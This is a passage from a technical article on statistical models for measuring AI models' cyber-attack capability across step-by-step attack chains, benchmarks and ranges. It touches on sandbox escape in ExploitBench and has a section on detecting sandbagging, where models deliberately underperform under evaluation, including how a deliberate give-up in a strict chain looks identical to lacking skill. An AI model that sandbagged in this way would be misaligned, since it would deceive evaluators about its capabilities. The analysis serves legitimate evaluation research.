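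According to Tutz, statisticians now widely accept that the partial credit model isn't a model of consecutive steps, and Masters's own later account describes the comparison correctly. A related dispute continues over what it means when the model's difficulties come out in the "wrong" order. David Andrich thinks this signals a problem with the categories. Tutz replies that the model doesn't require the difficulties to rise, which seems right. Their order alone therefore gives an evaluator no reason to discard a milestone.

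### The sequential model in an enforced chain

*On measurement properties of continuation ratio models* (Hemker, van der Ark and Sijtsma, 2001) recommends the sequential family when people take the steps in a fixed order, and suggests that the other two families might be used when the order isn't fixed. The order can come from the task, as in a strict attack chain, where the network imposes it, or from the scoring. In the paper's example, a test of spoken Dutch, the examiner assesses grammar only if the answer makes sense, and pronunciation only if the grammar is good enough.

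The table below shows a four-step chain for an AI model with ability 0.

| Step | Difficulty δ | Pass rate among runs that try it | Share of all runs that achieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Each share is the product of the pass rates up to that point, so the share for step 2 is 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.24. In the last column, step 3 looks harder than step 2, although it is two units easier, because runs that fail step 2 never reach it.

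Fitting the graded response model to the last column would give difficulties of −2.0, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.4. The difficulties rise because the shares fall, and they would rise in any strict chain, so rising difficulties in a graded analysis are no more informative than a perfect Guttman pattern.

The choice of family also affects predictions about stronger AI models. All three families can exactly match the shares above for a single AI model. But for an AI model two units higher in ability, the graded response model would predict a finish rate of 41%, the sequential model 60% and the partial credit model 86%. These predictions differ partly because a unit of ability means something slightly different in each family, and results from several AI models would help to calibrate it. An evaluator with results from only one or two AI models could still get very different forecasts depending on which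 family they selected in the software.

Full runs also give less information about θ, because a run includes attempts at only 2.3 of the four steps on average. At this level of ability, ten full runs contain about half as much information as ten attempts at each step from checkpoint starts. Most of the missing information would have come from steps 3 and 4, since fewer than a quarter of runs include an attempt at either one.

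Fitting the sequential model doesn't require special software. *A Steps Model to Analyze Partial Credit* (Verhelst, Glas and de Vries, 1997) presents a version in which each step is an ordinary Rasch item that a person sees only after passing the one before. An evaluator can therefore enter each attempted step as a separate Rasch item and leave out the rest.

The sequential model also corrects a bias in raw conditional pass rates. Suppose half the runs come from a model with ability −1 and half from a model with ability 1, and the chain has two steps, both of difficulty 0. Overall, 50% of runs pass the first step, but 61% of those that reach the second step pass it. The second step looks easier only because most of the weaker model's runs have already failed the first. The sequential model accounts for this through θ, as long as ability is the only relevant difference between the runs that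 reach the second step and those that don't.

That condition may not hold. A run that used most of its tokens on step 2 has fewer left for step 3, and a run that took good notes may do better on every later step. *Beyond Partial Credit*, a short note on models of this type, argues that there are usually too many "extraneous factors" for pure success or failure models to work well. This objection is weaker for an attack chain than for a human examiner's rating, because a run that fails a step of the chain cannot continue. It is still a good reason to check whether runs that reached a step with little budget left did worse on it.

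Adding up steps across several chains can also rank AI models in the wrong order. Hemker and colleagues proved that, under a sequential model, greater ability always leads to a higher expected total. A higher total, however, doesn't always mean higher expected ability, even if the sequential model is exactly right. The proof doesn't show that such reversals are common, but evaluators should still rank AI models by estimated ability when their totals are close.

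### When the other two families fit

The partial credit model is better suited to milestones that a run can achieve in any order. *The Partial Credit Model With Non-Sequential Solution Strategies* (Verhelst and Verstralen, 1991) shows that the model holds exactly when the items follow the Rasch model and the analyst sees only the number each person got right in each group. If a range has five sets of credentials that an attacker can collect in any order, the number collected could be scored as one partial credit item. The item's parameters would describe the counts, so the third parameter would not measure the difficulty of the third set of credentials.

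The graded response model makes most sense when a single result is judged against rising standards, such as how much of a network the attacker controls at the end. For a chain of steps, it can also estimate the ability an AI model needs for an even chance of getting at least as far as milestone 20. That may be all a decision-maker wants to know, but it doesn't measure how hard milestone 20 is for a run that reaches it.

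Many scenarios would need a combination of methods. An evaluator could use a sequential model for the steps that have to come in order, and treat a group of parallel milestones between two of those steps as a single item scored by the number completed. ExploitBench is an awkward case because AI models can attempt its flags in any order, even though some flags usually build on others.

### Does one ability explain the ExploitBench results?

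If a sequential Rasch model assumes a single ability for all steps, the gap in log-odds between two AI models should be the same at each transition between tiers. ExploitBench's published counts allow a rough test of this. The table shows how many flaws Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the only other model to get outside the sandbox, took to each tier.

| Transition | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gap in log-odds | Standard error |
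|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 5 to Tier 4 | 37 of 41 (90%) | 27 of 41 (66%) | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Tier 4 to Tier 3 | 35 of 37 (95%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Tier 3 to Tier 2 | 21 of 35 (60%) | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Tier 2 to control-flow hijack | 18 of 21 (86%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The gaps are compatible with a constant lead of about 2.1 units, which multiplies the odds of advancing by roughly eight. If the true gap were constant, chance would produce at least this much variation about 60% of the time. But the test is weak, so the gaps at the first two transitions would have to differ by about two units, a sevenfold difference in odds, before an analyst could be reasonably confident that they weren't equal.

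Unequal gaps wouldn't necessarily show that the models differ in more than one ability, either, because some transitions might discriminate better than others, as the items did in the benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied. A reversal would be stronger evidence, because differences in discrimination can change the size of a lead but not which model is ahead.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show such a reversal. GPT-5.5 was 0.4 units ahead at the transition from Tier 5 to Tier 4 and 0.9 units behind at the next one. That is a swing of 1.3 units, with a standard error of 0.75, and a swing at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. It is also the most conspicuous reversal among the leading models, so it is even weaker evidence than that figure suggests. It would be worth testing again on new flaws.

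The conditional rates help locate the hardest transition. For both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, it was from Tier 3 to Tier 2, where the model has to get outside the sandbox. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached Tier 3 a combined 38 times and never got further. Once Mythos Preview reached Tier 2, it advanced to control-flow hijack 86% of the time. The last transition was apparently easier for it than the one before, even though the totals keep falling from tier to tier.

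These figures are conditional pass rates only if the tiers are nested. At most four of Mythos Preview's Tier 3 results could have skipped Tier 4. If all four did, its rate at that transition would be 31 of 37, and its lead would fall from 2.9 units to 1.7. GPT-5.5's rate could also be lower than the table shows, for the same reason.

A second problem is that the flaws vary in difficulty, and models are more likely to reach the later transitions on the easier ones. GPT-5.5 attempted the move from Tier 3 to Tier 2 on only 13 flaws, compared with Mythos Preview's 35. Lee and Brumley report that the publicly available models did best on flaws in WebAssembly, a code format that V8 runs alongside JavaScript. GPT-5.5 got outside the sandbox on two flaws, both in WebAssembly. Mythos Preview's 18 complete successes were on six WebAssembly flaws, three in the compiler family and nine from an older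 set. Mythos Preview probably faced harder flaws on average at the later transitions, so the table may understate its lead there.

Merging three runs into one result seems to matter less. In single runs, Mythos Preview moved from Tier 3 to Tier 2 in 41 of 99 cases and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 31. If we again assume nesting, the gap between the two models is 2.3 units, close to the 2.1 in the merged results.

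A better analysis would give each flaw its own difficulty, β, and each transition another, τ:

log-odds of advancing = θ − β − τ.

This model separates the difficulty of the flaw from the difficulty of the step. It is also the only sequential model for which Hemker and colleagues could guarantee that the items, here the flaws, keep the same order of difficulty at every level of ability. It requires the results for each flaw in each run. The published totals don't contain these results, but the public transcripts could supply them for eight of the nine AI models.

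### Laboratory steps in a randomised trial

Researchers have also applied an ordered-outcome model outside cybersecurity, to people working in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research group Active Site in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks over eight weeks. The tasks modelled parts of a virology workflow with materials chosen to be safe. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

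The trial found no benefit on its main outcome, completing the three core tasks. Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. With so few successes, the trial provided little evidence about smaller effects. The researchers therefore divided four of the tasks into steps and recorded the furthest step each person completed. The language-model group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps.

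Hong and colleagues fitted a model from the graded response family to each task, with a single odds ratio for the effect of having a language model. The probability that the effect was positive ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. This is moderate evidence that the language models helped people get further, although the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

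The graded response family was a reasonable choice because the aim was to compare two groups' progress, not to estimate the difficulty of each step. But a single odds ratio assumes that the language models helped equally at every stage, and the published rates for two of the tasks suggest that they did not.

| Task and group | Reached the intermediate milestone | Completed the task | Completion rate after the milestone |
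|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular cloning, internet | 18 of 76 | 14 | 78% |
| Molecular cloning, language model | 22 of 77 | 12 | 55% |
| RNA measurement, internet | 7 of 76 | 5 | 71% |
| RNA measurement, language model | 14 of 77 | 8 | 57% |

In both tasks, more people in the language-model group reached the milestone, but a smaller share of those who did finished the task. Perhaps the models helped people get started and were less useful later. Or they may have helped weaker participants reach the milestone, which would lower the completion rate even if the models remained just as helpful. The numbers are also small enough for chance to explain the pattern. A sequential analysis would at least show the difference between the steps, which the single odds ratio averages over.

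The virus production task shows why researchers need to check that steps are nested. The published rates imply that 14 people in the language-model group completed the task but only 10 reached its intermediate milestone, so at least four completed the task without reaching the milestone. The milestone required 25% of cells to show a particular signal, and evidently people could complete the task with less. For the step-by-step analysis, the researchers used a 5% cut-off instead.

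The trial also offers some evidence of a general skill. When the researchers modelled success on all five tasks, models that gave each participant a skill level predicted the results much better than models that ignored who had done the task. This held even among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. But participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who failed at cell culture automatically failed at virus production too. Some of the apparent general skill may come from that rule, as it could in an enforced attack chain.

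## Estimating ability from few models, repeated runs and limited budgets

Exam boards fit item response models to the answers of thousands of students, but an evaluator of attack capability usually has about a dozen AI models, several of them closely related, and perhaps ten runs of each. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI results often don't meet the conditions that the standard estimation methods assume. With so few AI models, some estimates become infinite and others depend more on the analyst's assumptions than on the results.

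### Estimates with no finite value

If no AI model passes a milestone, raising the milestone's difficulty δ in the Rasch model always makes those failures more likely, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. If every AI model passes it, the best-fitting difficulty is negative infinity. Similarly, an AI model that passes every milestone or none, such as Models 1, 2 and 10 in the ten-model example, has no finite ability estimate.

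Ten failures in ten runs still set a lower limit on a milestone's difficulty. The AI model's chance of passing could plausibly be as high as 26%, so the difficulty is probably at least one unit above the model's ability, but the ten failures can't show whether it is two units above or twenty.

The slope, or discrimination, can also become infinite. In the ten-model example, only the two AI models with the highest totals passed milestone D. A steeper curve always separates those two from the other eight more sharply, so the estimated slope grows without limit. The same problem occurs in ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview was the only one of nine AI models to achieve code execution in the bare-model runs. It did so on 18 of the 41 flaws, and for those 18 the slope is infinite because only the strongest AI model succeeded. No AI model succeeded on the other 23, so their difficulty is infinite.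 Without further assumptions, a two-parameter model therefore gives no usable estimate for code execution on any of the 41 flaws.

Bigger benchmarks also have items that no run has solved. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and no run had solved 27 of them. Bulut left those tasks out when fitting a two-parameter model, which is normal practice because they don't help distinguish between test-takers. In a dangerous capability evaluation, though, such tasks are the milestones that the next AI model might be the first to pass, so it seems better to keep them and report only a lower limit for their difficulty.

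### Priors and fixed slopes

A common remedy is a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each value is before the analyst sees the results. It pulls extreme estimates towards more plausible values. If an AI model of ability 0 fails a milestone in all ten runs, a normal prior for the milestone's difficulty, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, gives a difficulty estimate of 2.2, which implies a 10% chance of passing. With twice the standard deviation, the same ten failures give an estimate of 3.3 and a 4% chance. Because the choice of prior can change the result this much, an evaluator who uses one should publish it and show the result under at least one other.

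Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how much priors help with slopes. They had 192 AI models, a large group for this field, but 5,067 usable items. They put one prior on the slopes and another on the intercepts, which combine slope and difficulty. They then split the AI models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and checked how steep the 25 steepest items from one half were in the other. They did this for two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

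| Benchmark | Discrimination retained without priors | Discrimination retained with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, most of the apparent discrimination was due to chance, and even with priors, about a third of it disappeared on AdvBench. An evaluator who uses one small group of AI models to pick the "most informative" milestones should therefore expect some of those milestones to be less informative than they seemed.

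An analyst can also give every item the same slope. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities, did this for a knowledge test in which 12 commercial AI models answered 3,773 four-choice questions on biology and chemistry. Twelve answers are far too few to estimate a slope for each question, so they set all the slopes to 1 and the chance of a lucky guess to 25%. They calculated each question's difficulty b from p, the share of the AI models that answered it correctly:

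b = log((1 − p) / (p − 0.25)).

The formula is undefined when p is 0.25 or less, so they raised any such p to 0.251, which gives a difficulty of 6.6. A question's difficulty is 2.1 if four of the 12 AI models answer it correctly and 6.6 if three do, so one answer changes it by 4.5 units. The highest difficulties in the question bank come from this rounding rule, and raising p to 0.26 instead would have lowered the maximum to 4.3.

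This had little effect on the ranking of the AI models, which was Jin and colleagues' main aim. When they left out each AI model in turn and recalculated the difficulties, the rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.99 in biology and 1.00 in chemistry. Errors in individual difficulties can average out over thousands of questions, but a 32-step chain has far fewer items.

Leave-one-out checks are easier to pass than they look, especially for difficulty estimates. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) also used 12 AI models, and found that its difficulty estimates correlated at 0.97 or more, on average, with estimates made with one model left out. But each new estimate uses 11 of the same 12 models. Even if all the questions were equally hard and their pass counts differed only by luck, the counts from 12 models and from 11 of them would correlate at about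 0.96, so this check can't establish that the difficulty estimates are good. Splitting the models into halves is more demanding, because the halves share no models.

Simulation is another useful check, and *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) sets out the steps. The analyst treats the fitted statistical model as true, generates a new response matrix from it, refits the model, and compares the new estimates with the old ones. Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues recommend this because 30 test-takers are too few to estimate item parameters well. Passing the check shows only that the design would work if the statistical model were correct.

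### Pooling runs, AI models and developers

Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck, and related AI models provide some information about one another. A hierarchical model uses both by splitting the ability shown in a run into parts:

θ = overall average + developer effect + AI-model effect + run effect.

The software estimates how much each kind of effect varies, then pulls uncertain estimates towards the average of their group, a method called *partial pooling*. Suppose one developer's AI models vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, and runs of the same AI model vary with a standard deviation of 2. After two runs, an AI model's own results get a third of the weight and the developer's average gets the rest. After 20 runs, its own results get 83%.

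Partial pooling usually makes ability estimates more accurate, but it can underestimate the most capable AI model, which is the one that matters most. Mythos Preview did far better on ExploitBench than the three other Claude models in the comparison. If an analyst had only a couple of runs of Mythos Preview, partial pooling would have pulled its estimated ability down towards theirs and understated the danger. Letting the developer's average rise with release date would help, as would publishing the unpooled estimate next to the pooled one.

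The hierarchy can separate two sources of variation only if the tests combine them in different ways. Bulut tried to separate the effect of the AI model from that of the *scaffold*, the program that gives it tools, prompts and retries. The table shows how much of the variation in ability each accounted for. The pair column covers variation specific to one combination of model and scaffold, including luck and differences in the number of attempts allowed.

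| Runs analysed | AI model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, the 35 runs in which AI models and scaffolds were mixed | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

Scaffolds seem very important in the first row, but 93 of its 111 AI models appeared in only one scaffold. For most of those runs, the split between model and scaffold effects depended more on the statistical assumptions than on the results. Cyber evaluators would have the same problem if they tested each developer's models only in that developer's own agent software. They could avoid it by running a few models in several scaffolds.

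A few bad records can also distort the hierarchy. The result files for two SWE-bench runs contradicted their reported scores, and one file marked every task as unsolved. Including these runs would have increased the pair variance more than fivefold.

The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on the comparison. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) repeated the same coding task many times and estimates that detecting one particular model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version. It estimates that distinguishing between the agents it tested, when they use the same AI model, takes roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent.

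*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, UK AISI, 2026) proposes adjusting the number of runs as the results come in. Testing stops once the 97% credible interval, the range that probably contains the success rate, is narrow enough. In nine trials, this method cut the planned attempts by 57% to 97% and changed the scores very little. Stopping early is riskier when successes are rare, so if the estimated rate falls below 1%, the software treats the interval as five times as wide. None of the nine trials had a success rate that low, and Pilditch checked this safeguard separately.

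With a flat prior, if an AI model never succeeds, it takes about 80 runs to narrow the interval for its success rate to five percentage points, and more than 400 to narrow it to one. Ten failed full runs of a range like The Last Ones therefore can't rule out a 1% success rate, which is another reason to use checkpoint starts.

### Checking for unusual patterns

Once an evaluator has estimated the difficulties, they can check whether an AI model's results are plausible for its ability. For example, if four separate milestones have difficulties −2, −1, 1 and 2, an AI model of ability 0 has a 41% chance of passing only the two easy ones and a 0.1% chance of passing only the two hard ones. Both patterns have two passes, so the Rasch model gives them the same ability estimate, but the second is suspicious. A *person-fit* statistic measures how unusual a pattern is for the estimated ability. The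 usual version takes the logarithm of the pattern's probability, subtracts the expected value of that logarithm at that ability, and divides by its standard deviation.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used person-fit to look for *sandbagging*, in which an AI model deliberately behaves differently during a test. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which raises the score on a safety test because refusing a harmful request counts as a success. On an attack test, a sandbagging model would lower its score instead. They set the statistic to wrongly flag 10% of normal models.

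| Where the AI model changed its behaviour | Person-fit alone | Person-fit plus comparison with earlier ability |
|---|---|---|
| Only in one category of harm, or only after a trigger phrase | 80–100%, depending on the prompt | 94–97% |
| On every item | 35% | 94–97% |

Person-fit detects selective changes because they make results on some items unexpectedly different from the rest. An AI model that is equally cautious everywhere looks like a normal model with a different score, so an evaluator needs a record of the model's earlier ability to notice the change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did only 10 or 11 runs for each prompt and type of sandbagging. They also acknowledge that prompted models may be easier to catch than models trained to hide what they can do. Their benchmarks measure refusals and truthfulness, and nobody seems to have tested the method on attack capability.

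Person-fit statistics can't detect anything unusual in a single run of a strict attack chain. The model must pass each step to reach the next, so its row of passes and failures is always in order. A model that deliberately gives up at step 17 produces the same row as one that lacks the skill to continue. Comparing many runs may reveal more. If a model fails an easy step half the time but always passes the harder steps after it when it reaches them, its conditional pass rates look odd even though every row is in order. Starting runs from checkpoints partway along the chain would make out-of-order rows possible.

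### Running out of tokens

If a run at The Last Ones uses up its 100 million tokens while working on step 18, the result doesn't show whether the model can do that step. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. In a medical study, a patient who is alive when the study ends has survived for at least that long, and recording a death on the final day would make the treatment look worse than it was. Similarly, scoring an unfinished step as 0 can make a model look less capable than it is.

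In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) writes a benchmark score as a function of the AI model's ability, the agent protocol, the budget and the judge, and warns that scores at one fixed budget can understate systems' abilities or change their ranking. CAISI reduces the problem by combining item response models with fixed scaffolds and a token budget that weights different kinds of token. This makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't show what an AI model could do with more tokens.

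A version of the sequential model can allow for budgets by tracking progress over time. The analyst divides each run into intervals of, say, 5 million tokens and asks whether it achieved its next milestone in each one. Let h be the chance that a run achieves milestone r in a given interval, if it has achieved the previous milestone but not yet this one. Then

log(h / (1 − h)) = θ − δᵣ + β log(t) + γu,

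where t counts the intervals since the run reached the step and u is the share of its total budget that it has already used. A negative β means that a run becomes less likely to succeed the longer it has been stuck. A negative γ means that runs do worse late in their budget, perhaps because they have too much earlier work to keep track of.

This is a *discrete-time survival model*. If h stays constant, a run that achieves the step in its third interval has probability (1 − h)²h. A run whose budget ends after three unsuccessful intervals has probability (1 − h)³, which counts the time it spent without assuming that it would never have succeeded. Steps that the run never reached don't enter the calculation. Ordinary logistic regression can fit the model if the data have one row per interval, which requires a record of when the run achieved each milestone.

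Suppose two AI models each have a 20% chance of passing step 18 in any interval. One reaches the step with ten intervals left and passes it 89% of the time, while the other has only two left and passes it 36% of the time. The ordinary sequential model would put them 2.7 units apart on step 18, although they are equally good at it. Under the survival model, both have the same h on that step, and the faster one scores higher for getting through the earlier steps quickly.

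The model assumes that, after accounting for ability and budget, being cut off is unrelated to a run's chances of success. This may be wrong, because a run that was slow on earlier steps reaches the current step late, hits the limit sooner, and may be slow on this step too. Adding a run effect should help. Agents that choose to stop early need separate treatment, since they may stop because they are stuck.

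The survival model also can't safely predict results at much larger budgets. If a run has a constant 5% chance of passing the step in each interval of 5 million tokens, its chance of passing is 64% by 100 million tokens and 87% by 200 million. But the runs that haven't passed by 100 million tokens may have permanently settled on a bad approach, in which case the pass rate stays at 64%. Ten runs would rarely show which is true, so the evaluator has to run some with the larger budget.

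Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, suggest modelling effort, as exam researchers do with response times. In their formula, the computation an AI model uses depends on the task, its general tendency to think for longer, and outside factors such as hardware. Combining this formula with the survival model could help to distinguish an AI model that is good at a step from one that simply uses more computation on it.

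### One ability or several?

All these methods become harder to use if attacks require more than one ability. Suppose a step involves exploiting a flaw and keeping track of the network, and an AI model has a 90% chance of managing the first but only a 30% chance of managing the second. A *noncompensatory* statistical model multiplies these chances, which puts the AI model's chance of passing at 27%. A *compensatory* one adds the abilities together, so strength in one makes up for weakness in the other, and would put the chance at 79%.

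Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found evidence for two abilities of this kind. They gave 1,040 planning puzzles of eight types to 11 open-weight models. Most of the models tried the puzzles in three ways: answering directly, reasoning first, and working through the puzzle in files. The researchers counted each combination of AI model and method as a separate test-taker, so they did not have to assume how a larger reasoning budget affects ability. Lower values are better in every column of the table below. AIC and BIC are measures of fit that penalise extra parameters.

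| Statistical model | Error on held-out answers | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.357 | 21,245 | 21,460 |
| Two abilities, compensatory | 0.353 | 23,033 | 23,462 |
| Two abilities, noncompensatory | 0.325 | 20,978 | 21,408 |

Huang and colleagues distinguish operational reasoning, which is judging whether an action is possible and what it will change, from structural enumeration, which is working out what is reachable from a given position. Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but barely improved structural enumeration.

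The BIC result is weaker evidence for two abilities than it looks, because BIC's penalty grows with the sample size and the published figures imply a sample size of nine. With ten or more, BIC would have been better for one ability. The held-out error is stronger evidence for two, and an experiment also supports them. When the researchers supplied a complete list of reachable states, one AI model's accuracy on the reachability puzzles rose from 57% to 70%. Across the test, this help raised the model's estimated structural ability without clearly changing its operational ability, which is hard to explain with a single ability.

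A similar split is plausible in cyber ranges, because attackers also have to choose individual actions and work out which parts of a network they can reach. But the puzzles are far simpler than a network, and the largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, so much more capable models may not have the same weakness.

Safety behaviour also seems to involve several traits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that two factors explained 69% of the variation in their data, and a third raised this to 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. AI models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless requests that look harmful, so averaging the two scores would cancel out part of what each measures. Even with 134 AI models in this part of the analysis, the researchers were confident only that there were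 at least two factors.

A dozen AI models are too few to show how closely two abilities are related. In *FUSE*, the correlations between a model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to manipulation and the severity of its harmful answers ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. With 12 AI models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.8, so the abilities could be anything from unrelated to nearly the same.

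Evaluators can still test whether modelling more than one ability improves predictions. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) predicted the pass rates of 287 runs of an evolving agent from a small number of test items. With ten items, a Rasch model was off by 10.9 percentage points on average, and a two-parameter model with several abilities was off by 5.1. The second model also let slopes vary between items, so part of the improvement may come from that. It would make sense to group attack milestones by function before seeing any results, and to keep the groups separate only if that improves predictions for new runs.

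### Does θ measure anything real?

Jo and Wilson object that θ is a parameter "defined by a specific generative model, not the empirical accuracy". Two AI models can answer the same share of questions correctly and get different ability estimates, because their mistakes fall on different items. When Jo and Wilson tested seven open-source models, one model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower θ on the task with easier questions. They also tried two statistical models based on separate skills. Adding a "world knowledge" skill to one of these raised the estimates of social reasoning from the same answers, because missing knowledge could now account for some of the failures.

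The objection is weaker against a plain Rasch model. If every AI model attempts the same items, the Rasch estimate of ability, θ, depends only on the total score, so AI models with equal accuracy always get equal estimates. Their estimates can differ if the analyst lets slopes vary between items or adds a guessing term, or if the AI models attempt different steps, as they do in an attack chain.

Jo and Wilson argue that average accuracy also rests on an assumption about what ability means, because it treats every question as equally informative. Counting attack steps makes the same assumption about each step. Jo and Wilson accept using a benchmark as a convenient guide to progress or to predict real outcomes, but they want evaluators to state their assumptions and check whether the conclusions hold under another reasonable theory.

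Another reply is that θ is useful for predicting new results, but Bulut's evidence for this is mixed. For Terminal-Bench runs whose AI model and scaffold had both appeared in other runs, the item response model predicted the success rate with an average error of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the average of the same AI model's other runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the simple average did slightly better, with an error of 7.2 points against 7.4. Taking difficulty into account helped much more with short tests. With 25 randomly chosen tasks, the raw share solved differed from the full score by 7.0 points, while an estimate that used the tasks' difficulties differed by 4.8. Choosing tasks to suit the AI model's ability reduced the error to 3.2.

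Good predictions don't prove that θ is a real property of an AI model. The psychologist Denny Borsboom's realist account of validity, which the textbook *AI Measurement Science* teaches, requires that the ability exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Huang and colleagues' experiment comes closer to showing this, because they changed one part of the task and mainly one ability estimate moved. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent experiment on attack milestones. Until someone does, it is safer to treat θ as a summary of results on particular scenarios at a particular budget, and to publish the raw pass rates with it.

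## Putting different scenarios on one scale with test equating

Two AI models tested in different scenarios can both have an ability θ of 0 even though one is much more capable. The Rasch model's predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty leaves them unchanged. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero, often by setting the average ability to 0. If one team does this for weak AI models on one network and another team does it for strong ones on a second network, the average AI model in each group gets an ability of 0. When items have their own slopes, the size of a unit is also arbitrary.

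Step numbers are no easier to compare. Step 17 of a 32-step chain is 53% of the way through, and step 5 of a 7-step chain is 71%, but both percentages depend on how finely the builders divided the attack. If they merged the first ten steps of the long chain into one, the same progress through the same network would count as step 8 of 23, or 35%.

Exam boards face a similar problem when they set a new paper each year. They solve it with *test equating*, which converts scores on one test into scores on another.

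### What equating requires

Exam statisticians usually reserve "equating" for conversions that make two tests interchangeable, so that it shouldn't matter to candidates which one they take. This requires both tests to measure the same ability. The Last Ones tests whether an AI model can explore a network and keep track of what it finds, and ExploitBench doesn't, so no formula could make the two interchangeable.

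The tests also have to be equally reliable, meaning that luck affects both sets of scores to the same degree. If 41 flaws gave a reliability of 0.90, on a scale where 1 means luck plays no part, 20 similar flaws would give about 0.81. Running each AI model more often reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but scores on the shorter test still depend more on which flaws its designers happened to choose.

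A third condition is symmetry, which means that converting a score to the other test and back should return the original score. Ordinary regression isn't symmetric. If two tests have a correlation of 0.8, regression predicts that an AI model two standard deviations above average on one will be 1.6 above average on the other. Converting the 1.6 back gives 1.28 instead of the original 2.

Finally, the conversion should be the same whichever group of AI models the analyst bases it on. Results from UK AISI suggest that its tests would not meet this requirement. GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on the institute's narrow cyber tasks, but like the older Opus 4.5 on its cyber ranges. A conversion based only on Claude models would therefore overestimate how far GLM-5.2 gets in a range.

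The choice of test also changed the apparent standing of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. CAISI (2026) found that it was roughly level with two-month-old American models on the benchmarks its developer had chosen to report. On CAISI's own suite, committed to in advance, it was roughly level with the eight-month-old GPT-5.

Looser kinds of linking have weaker requirements than equating. *Calibration* puts tests of the same ability on one scale even if they differ in length, difficulty or reliability. *Concordance* matches scores that have the same percentile rank in some group, as American universities do with the SAT and the ACT, two admissions tests with different content. A concordance table can change when the group changes. *Prediction* only estimates one score from another, and doesn't have to be symmetric.

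Full equating might be possible between two versions of one scenario that the same team built to the same specification. Calibration is realistic for different scenarios that need similar skills, such as two corporate networks. Between a corporate network and a browser engine, probably only concordance or prediction is possible.

Jin and colleagues are more pessimistic, and argue that "no amount of post-hoc normalization" can make benchmarks comparable if nobody designed them to share a scale. Their argument is convincing for the three measures in their own framework (an ability estimate, a set of rubric scores and a rate of non-compliance), but less so for two networks that both score milestones as passed or failed. If several AI models attempt both networks, the analyst can check whether one ability estimate per model predicts both sets of results.

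### Shared AI models and shared milestones

An analyst can link two tests if the same AI models attempt both, or if both tests contain some of the same milestones.

AI models suit the shared-taker design better than people do, because a fresh copy carries over no fatigue or memory from the first test. Suppose the same five AI models have an average ability of 0.5 on one scenario's scale and −0.3 on another's. If the units match, adding 0.8 to every score from the second scenario puts both on the first scale. The settings have to match as well, because an AI model with a much larger token budget is not really the same test-taker. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its narrow suite and up to 100 million in its ranges, which is 40 times as many.

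The AI models that have attempted both tests are rarely a typical group. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the gaps in AI results as missing by design, since newer models tend to be more capable. Older models often have results only on old tests, and newer models only on new ones. The link between the two tests then depends on the few models in between, some of which may have scored close to 0% on one test or 100% on the other.

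Tests that share some milestones, called *anchors*, can be put on one scale even if different AI models take each test. To create an anchor, a builder could copy the same flawed server into two networks and start runs from a checkpoint just before it. The method relies on a property of the Rasch model that *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, calls test-free measurement. If the Rasch model is correct, the estimated gap between two AI models should be the same whichever milestones they attempt, apart from chance.

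### A worked example with four anchors

Suppose an evaluator has fitted the old and new tests separately, and four milestones appear in both.

| Anchor | Difficulty on the old test | Difficulty on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −1.52 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.24 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.72 |
| Mean | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.8 |

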